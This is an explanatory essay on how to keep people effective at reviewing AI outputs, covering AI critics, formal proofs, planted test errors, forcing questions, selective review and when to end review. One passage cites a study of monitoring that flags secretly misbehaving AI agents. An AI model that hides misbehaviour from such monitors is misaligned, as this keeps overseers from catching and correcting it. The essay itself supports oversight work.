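An AI critic reads another model's output and points out possible errors. This can save a lot of time, because a reviewer told that line 40 may be wrong can check it first. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but also wrote outputs that were harder to criticise, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). Improvements in critics may therefore only offset the growing difficulty of finding errors. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, helped people find errors, but people using it did no better than CriticGPT alone, as Shi and colleagues note.

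An AI critic is much less useful if it tends to miss the same errors the first model makes. Shi and colleagues measured this overlap as a correlation, where zero means one checker's mistakes are unrelated to the other's and one means both fail on exactly the same items. The correlation was 0.41 between people working alone and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini.

To see what these numbers imply, suppose that two checkers are each wrong on a share e of items and that their errors have correlation φ. When the first is wrong, the chance that the second is wrong too is:

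e + φ(1 − e)

With an error rate e of 35% for each checker, roughly the rate in this study, the second checker would correct 65% of the first one's errors if their mistakes were unrelated. At a correlation of 0.41 it would correct 38%, and at 0.60 only 26%, even though it would still be 65% accurate on its own.

Sonnet's and Gemini's mistakes overlap even though the models come from different companies, so buying the critic from another supplier does not make it independent. People's mistakes also overlap with a model's, partly because some questions are hard for everyone, but the overlap is smaller. On the items set aside for testing, someone who always picked the right answer when at least one source had it would score 78% to 79% choosing between a model and people, but 74.9% choosing between the two models.

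In practice, nobody knows in advance which source to believe. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, sources and confidence measures for choosing between the person's answer and the model's. Even with the best rule for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points worse than always using the more accurate source. Models are sometimes confident when they are wrong, and a person never sees those errors if answers are assigned by confidence.

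People's judgements are most useful when their errors differ from the model's, but the help in this study made their errors more alike. A critic is safer if it supplies something the reviewer can verify separately, such as an input that should make the program fail. The reviewer can run the program with that input to see whether it fails, even if the critic shares the program author's mistakes.

### Proofs that a program can check

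Checking can be made most reliable for mathematical proofs. A proof assistant such as Lean is a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a program can confirm every step. The program applies fixed rules of logic, so it rejects a faulty argument even if it is fluent, and nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). A month later, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its agents had done the same for the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and the agents took 24 days. They also found errors in the published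 arguments, most of them minor.

No reviewer could read 15,000 pages closely for every such result. With a computer-checked proof, the reviewer instead has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem and that the proof doesn't assume anything it should have proved. Fermat's Last Theorem has a short statement: if n is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The statement of the Kepler conjecture takes more care to check because it relies on a definition of how densely an arrangement of spheres fills space. If that definition were wrong, the program could correctly verify a different theorem.

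If a software team could prove that its code meets a short written specification, reviewers could check the specification instead of the code. Suppose 1% of specifications contain a mistake that costs 2,000, and that finding such a mistake takes two minutes on average. The best check then lasts about 4.6 minutes and finds 90% of the mistakes. If reviewers had to search the code instead, with the same error rate but a search time of 20 minutes, it would not be worth reading at all.

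The method works only if someone can specify exactly, in advance, what a correct output is. That is possible for much of mathematics and for some software, such as encryption, compilers or rules about who may open a file. It would also be possible for the program that totals charges and refunds. But if the specification assumes that each customer has one account and some have two, the code can be proved to meet the specification and still get those customers' totals wrong.

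Most written work has no such specification. No program can prove that a medical summary includes everything the next doctor needs, that a policy is wise or that a briefing for a minister is fair. Programs can still check parts of these documents, such as whether a cited case exists, a quotation matches its source or a column of figures adds up. But a reviewer still needs to read the case to judge whether it supports the argument.

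## Ways to keep reviewers checking

Reviewers who have given up checking may never discover that a new tool would let them find errors. To get them checking again, an organisation can change how often they find an error, how much time they have or whether anyone acts on their reports. Airports face a similar problem, because baggage screeners look for weapons that almost never appear.

### Planted weapons at airports

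Many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. It typically does this to 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns at once whether the software planted it. If so, the screener inspects the image again without the fake. If not, staff examine the bag itself. The software also records hits and misses, and according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

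Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher at catching planted images had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught 79% of the smuggled items, a smaller share than they caught of the planted images, so the planted images make screeners look better than they are.

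Telling a good screener from a poor one also takes many planted images. Each screener had to see 93 to 189 of them, depending on the period, for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues recommend a higher standard when a low score has consequences for the screener. Meeting that standard would have taken 159 to 324 images per screener.

This study can't show whether planted images kept screeners alert, because every screener saw them. Laboratory evidence on that point is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007 to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was interrupting the search, in which people received no feedback, with short bursts in which targets were common and people did receive feedback. They found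 more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. Making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs did not help. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases improved detection no more than having two people screen each case.

Planted cases are more clearly useful for measurement. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to specialists' ordinary work. The specialists missed a much larger share of these cancers than when they read the same cases in a set where cancer was common. A test full of errors can therefore exaggerate the share of errors a reviewer would catch on a normal day.

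### Planting errors in AI outputs

In the running example, a reviewer who spends 16 minutes on each code change finds 55% of defects if finding one takes 20 minutes on average. Since 5% of changes contain a defect, the reviewer finds one in about 2.8% of changes. If the team plants defects in a further 10% of changes, this rises to about 8.3%. For a reviewer who judges the work by recalling three random checks, as people may have done in Teodorescu and Erev's grid experiment, the chance of recalling no finds would then fall from 92% to 77%. This should keep more people checking, but many would still conclude that they rarely find anything.

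The team could also use planted defects to estimate how many real ones its reviewers miss. Suppose the reviewers catch 22 of 40 planted defects and find 11 real ones over the same period. If real defects are as easy to find as planted ones, the changes they checked contained about 20 real ones. But if real defects are harder to find and reviewers catch only 25% of them, there were 44, and the estimate of 20 is far too low.

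Planted errors can be easier to find because they look fake. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 83 professional screeners search X-ray images from a large European airport. About one planted image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to everything around it. The odd angles made weapons slightly easier to spot. Without them, screeners would have missed an estimated 12.8% of the planted items instead of 11.7%. Screeners interviewed for *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) also described weapons placed where they were so easy to find that no terrorist would have put them there.

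A defect inserted into an agent's code might also stand out, perhaps because its style differs from the surrounding lines. Reviewers could then learn to spot inserted defects without examining what the code does.

Planting defects also takes time. Someone has to write them and make sure that none reaches customers, and reviewers have to recheck the altered changes after the defects are removed. In the running example, this second review would add about 10% to the checking time. Telling reviewers immediately whether a defect was planted carries another risk. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once they learn that the software planted nothing. A code reviewer might likewise drop a justified suspicion on hearing that the defect was not a test. Occasional tests without an immediate reveal, like the airport's covert tests,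 would discourage this.

Some organisations already plant errors to test people who review AI work. Anthropic did this when it showed its paid testers the dangerous command. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, suggests "mystery shopping" in *Human review*, its guidance on auditing AI. In these exercises, an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information when they disagree with the AI, to make sure that their input is meaningful. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends inserting errors regularly and sharing the anonymised results with the whole team. No published trial appears to have tested whether planted errors keep people checking AI outputs over months of work.

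### What people learn from seeing a machine fail

Warning people that a machine can fail may do much less than letting them see it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested this with 23 engineering students who ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid raised the alarm and diagnosed the fault. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, about half of them also saw the aid miss two out of ten faults, and learned whether they had noticed the misses.

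In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the groups did about equally well (22% and 18% missed it), presumably because both had now seen it fail.

Experiencing one kind of failure did not protect students against another. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper had found the reverse pattern. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but were no more watchful while the aid reported no fault.

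These experiments were small and used a simulated control room, but they suggest a limit to what planted errors can teach. A reviewer who keeps seeing planted mistakes in customers' totals may get better at checking totals and still miss clashes in a timetable. The team can vary the errors it plants, but it can't plant a kind nobody has noticed yet.

People also have to recognise the failures they meet. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people judged whether an AI had correctly extracted greenhouse gas figures from company reports. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures themselves, making the first three all wrong for some participants and all right for others. This made no meaningful difference to how people judged the next seven. The early errors may have had so little effect because participants had to notice them for themselves, whereas Bahner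 and colleagues' students received feedback on the faults they had missed.

A team could start new reviewers on changes with many planted defects that a careful check will expose, tell them how they did, and then gradually reduce the share of planted defects. Early catches would give them the experience of control that, in Maier and Seligman's revised theory, protects against passivity. This use of the theory is plausible but untested. The team should tell newcomers that the early error rate is artificial. Otherwise they may raise too many false alarms and, when defects become less frequent, conclude that the AI has improved.

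Experienced reviewers need feedback too, because they rarely hear about the errors they missed. Confirming every clean output could make them more reluctant to report rare errors, as Caruso and colleagues found in visual search. The team could instead tell them about planted errors and real ones discovered later. Each report should include the input or source that would have exposed the error, so that the reviewer learns a better way to check.

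### Reading fewer outputs closely

The reviewer in the running example has 240 minutes a day for 100 changes, five of which contain a defect. The table compares a brief look at every change with 16 minutes on each of 15 changes.

| How the reviewer spends 240 minutes | Defects caught | Caught if understanding each change takes two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes on each of 100 changes | 0.57 | 0.10 |
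| 16 minutes on each of 15 random changes | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 16 minutes on each of 15 changes that contain half the defects | 1.38 | 1.26 |

If reviewers can start looking for defects immediately, they catch more by checking every change briefly than by checking a random sample more thoroughly, because they find defects fastest in the first minutes of each search. But if they need two minutes to understand a change, a brief check leaves only 24 seconds to look for defects, and they catch almost four times as many by checking the random sample.

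Choosing the right changes to check makes a bigger difference. If the 15 changes contain half of the day's defects, the reviewer catches 1.26 of them, even after allowing for the time needed to understand the changes. About one check in 12 then finds a real defect. The team would get roughly the same find rate by planting defects in 10% of changes, but with better selection it doesn't have to invent any. It still misses almost four defects a day, so better selection can't replace better tests or a slower agent.

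*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests looking for changes to sensitive files, weak test evidence and irreversible actions. It cites work by Kale and colleagues in which sending only suspicious cases to a person raised the detection rate by about 15% compared with reviewing everything, when 1% of harmless cases triggered a false alarm. Their test involved secretly misbehaving AI agents, so the gain may differ for ordinary code defects. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would send reviewers 10,000 of every million harmless actions.

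How much people need to review also depends on how well a system's doubtful outputs can be separated from its good ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability target of 76%.

If reviewers see only the changes that a filter selects, they learn nothing about defects in the rest. Random audits of the rest let the team estimate the overall error rate. Suppose the reviewer spends three of the 15 daily reviews on changes chosen at random from those the filter did not select. The daily catch falls from 1.26 to about 1.1, because most of these changes are sound. Over 20 working days, the reviewer audits 60 of them and probably finds only one defect. That is too few for a precise estimate,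 but if their error rate jumped to 30%, the audits would find about nine. To calculate the rate, the team also needs to know how many defects the audits miss, which it can estimate by planting known defects.

### Making people think before they approve

Some designs, called "cognitive forcing functions", make people think about an answer before they can accept it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to fields such as medicine and aviation, where they included checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

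*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), the best-known test with AI, asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

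When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its suggestion right away followed it 64% of the time and identified the right ingredient 8% of the time. People using the forcing designs followed it 48% of the time and identified the right ingredient 27% of the time. People without the AI got 49% right on the same meals, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Averaged over all the meals, including those where the AI was right, the forcing designs made no significant difference to accuracy.

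Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate suggestions, and those who did better when the AI was wrong also tended to be less keen on using the system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a team that chooses its review tools by user satisfaction may therefore reject the ones that work. On the full task of removing one ingredient and choosing the best replacement, the forcing designs significantly improved performance when the AI was wrong only for people who enjoy demanding thought.

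Reviewers can quickly make their own choice before seeing the AI's when the task is to pick an ingredient, but a developer who had to write a code change before seeing the agent's version would lose most of the time the agent saves. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests quicker versions, such as asking the reviewer to name the most likely failure before seeing the test results. The question can also be specific to the change. If the agent has changed who may open a file, the review form could ask which refused request shows that access is still restricted.

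Such questions could steer people away from the overly general checks that Dissanayake and colleagues observed. The researchers conclude that users need help recognising when their evidence cannot support the conclusion they are about to draw.

A stricter form requires a check before the reviewer can finish the task. For the program that adds up charges and refunds, the reviewer might have to enter a customer with a refund, work out the correct total and record what the program returns. Someone reviewing a briefing might have to paste in the sentence that supports each figure, and software could confirm that the sentence appears in the source. Reviewers can still choose an easy case or ask another AI to fill in the form. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that experienced reviewers may learn to enter meaningless text, so the team should measure whether the form helps reviewers catch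 more errors.

Reviewers may object less often when objecting takes more work than accepting. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, some participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They flagged fewer figures than the other participants, accepting more wrong ones but rejecting fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). But where a missed error costs ten times as much as a false alarm, as in the running example, discouraging objections could do more harm than good. A better form would let the reviewer report a problem in one line and leave the correction to someone else.

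### Pay, rotation and fewer requests

Paying people for accuracy sometimes makes them check more carefully, as it did in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiment. But Beck and colleagues offered the most accurate 10% of participants a £0.75 bonus and found no meaningful effect. The bonus was small, and most people could not win it. The task may also have been too hard for extra motivation to help. Participants caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules.

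Rewarding careful review is also difficult because employers don't know which approvals were wrong. Paying for each error reported encourages false alarms, and paying for each output reviewed encourages reviewers to approve outputs without reading them. Employers could plant errors and score reviewers on those, but reviewers would then have even more reason to learn what planted errors look like.

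Rotation gives tired or bored reviewers different work. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually switched positions about every 20 minutes. Coney recommends rotating AI review between teams, bringing in outside experts and appointing a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for errors that others missed. A reviewer new to a queue has not spent months watching the AI succeed, but needs longer to understand the work. If understanding a change takes six minutes instead of two, a 16-minute review finds 39% of defects instead of 50%. Moving reviewers between queues they already know would avoid some of this loss.

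Teams can also interrupt people less often. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands, ten of them dangerous, and an automatic filter sends only 50 to the user, including nine of the dangerous ones. The user has far fewer requests to review, and the share that are dangerous rises from 1% to 18%, which gives the user much more reason to look closely. However, one dangerous command runs without anyone seeing it.

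### Making reports count

A team that ignores most reports gives its reviewers good reason to stop checking, however good their tools are. The ICO advises organisations to give reviewers enough independence to influence senior decisions, and to log every time a reviewer overrides the AI and why. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* proposes testing the process by sending a real rejection through it to see whether the work stops. If the agent keeps working while a report waits for an answer, it may build on the faulty change, making a later rejection harder to carry out.

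Reviewers should have no more power to stop work than they need. In the running example, each false alarm costs 200, so a reviewer who wrongly rejects 5% of good changes costs the team an average of 9.5 per change reviewed. If each false alarm stopped the whole agent, at a cost of 2,000, the average would be 95, more than the 55 that a 16-minute check is worth when the team acts on every report. A reviewer should therefore be able to hold a single change on their own judgement, but stop the whole agent only when the possible damage is much greater.

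Reviewers also need to hear what happened to their reports. A reviewer who never gets a reply may believe that nobody reads the reports, even if the team fixes every defect. A short message with a link to the correction takes little time to send and shows the reviewer that checking changes the result.

### Matching the measure to the cause

The table lists common reasons reviewers give up, measures that address each reason, and measures that could make matters worse. These pairings follow from the evidence and calculations above, but nobody has compared the measures in tests with people who review AI outputs.

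| Why the reviewer has stopped | Measures that should help | What could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are rare | A well-chosen sample, planted errors | Confirming every clean output |
| Errors are too hard to find | Tests, access to sources, then practice with errors they can find | Demanding more time on each output |
| Reports change nothing | Power to hold an output, replies to reports | Praise for finding planted errors |
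| Outputs look right | Questions that require a check, experience of the AI's failures | An AI explanation that defends the output |
| There is too little time | A smaller sample, fewer requests | A compulsory question about every output |

Demanding more effort from reviewers does harm when errors are almost impossible to find. If a defect takes an average of 100 minutes to find, a ten-minute check in the running example is worth 9.5 and costs 10. A manager who orders 30-minute checks raises the value to about 26 and the cost to 30, so the net loss per change grows from 0.5 to about 4. The reviewer would also spend an average of about 39 hours checking for each defect found, which would give a reviewer who already suspected that checking was futile much stronger evidence for it.

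A compulsory question can use up the time reviewers need for checking. If answering it takes two minutes for each of 100 changes, it uses 200 of the reviewer's 240 minutes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a study of pathologists by Rosbach and colleagues in which time pressure made the errors from following wrong AI advice more serious, but not more frequent. A team that adds a question should therefore review fewer outputs or allow more time.

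Reviewers can also learn from planted errors that the organisation cares more about the test than the work, if they get immediate praise for catching a planted error but no reply when they report a real one.

### When to end human review openly

Sometimes no affordable measure will make review worthwhile. In the running example, if understanding a change takes two minutes, a brief look at all 100 changes catches 0.1 defects a day. This saves the team about 200, but the reviewer's time costs 240, before counting false alarms. The team would lose less by approving the changes unread. It would do better still if the reviewer examined 15 well-chosen changes, which would save about 2,500, or spent the time writing tests.

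Ending review openly also keeps people from mistaking an approval for a check. Customers, managers and later reviewers may take fewer precautions if they believe someone has already examined an output. If they know nobody has, they can test it themselves, limit what it can affect or decide not to use it.

UK data protection law already makes a similar distinction. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes employers who believed their recruitment software only supported human decisions. In one example, a hiring manager looks closely at candidates the software marks green, but only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The regulator treats these rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Employers must either give every candidate meaningful human consideration or accept that the decision is automated and apply the legal safeguards, including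 a way to contest the decision.

The main objection is that an organisation might give its reviewers too little time, then cite their failure to catch anything as a reason to remove them. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told American Banker that there is "always a commercial incentive" to do so. Before ending review, the organisation should therefore find out what reviewers catch when they have enough time, suitable tools and the authority to act. In the running example, the well-chosen sample was useful even though the brief look was worthless.

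There may also be no adequate substitute for a human reviewer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that nobody can list every way an agent might fail before it goes into use, and that most organisations cannot afford to test long sequences of actions thoroughly. It concludes that people need to supervise agents while the agents work. But supervision does not protect against failures that the supervisor cannot detect or stop.

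If errors could do serious harm and neither people nor tests can find them, the organisation can slow the system down, restrict it to actions that people can undo, or not use it for that task. Hall gives the example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes, which a person then spends 11 hours verifying. The bank could prepare the documents by hand instead. Approving them unread would save the 11 hours but leave the bank and its customers bearing the risk of errors.

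For low-stakes outputs, the organisation can record "not reviewed" where it used to record an approval. Developers who later train a model on the records will then know not to treat those outputs as approved by a person.
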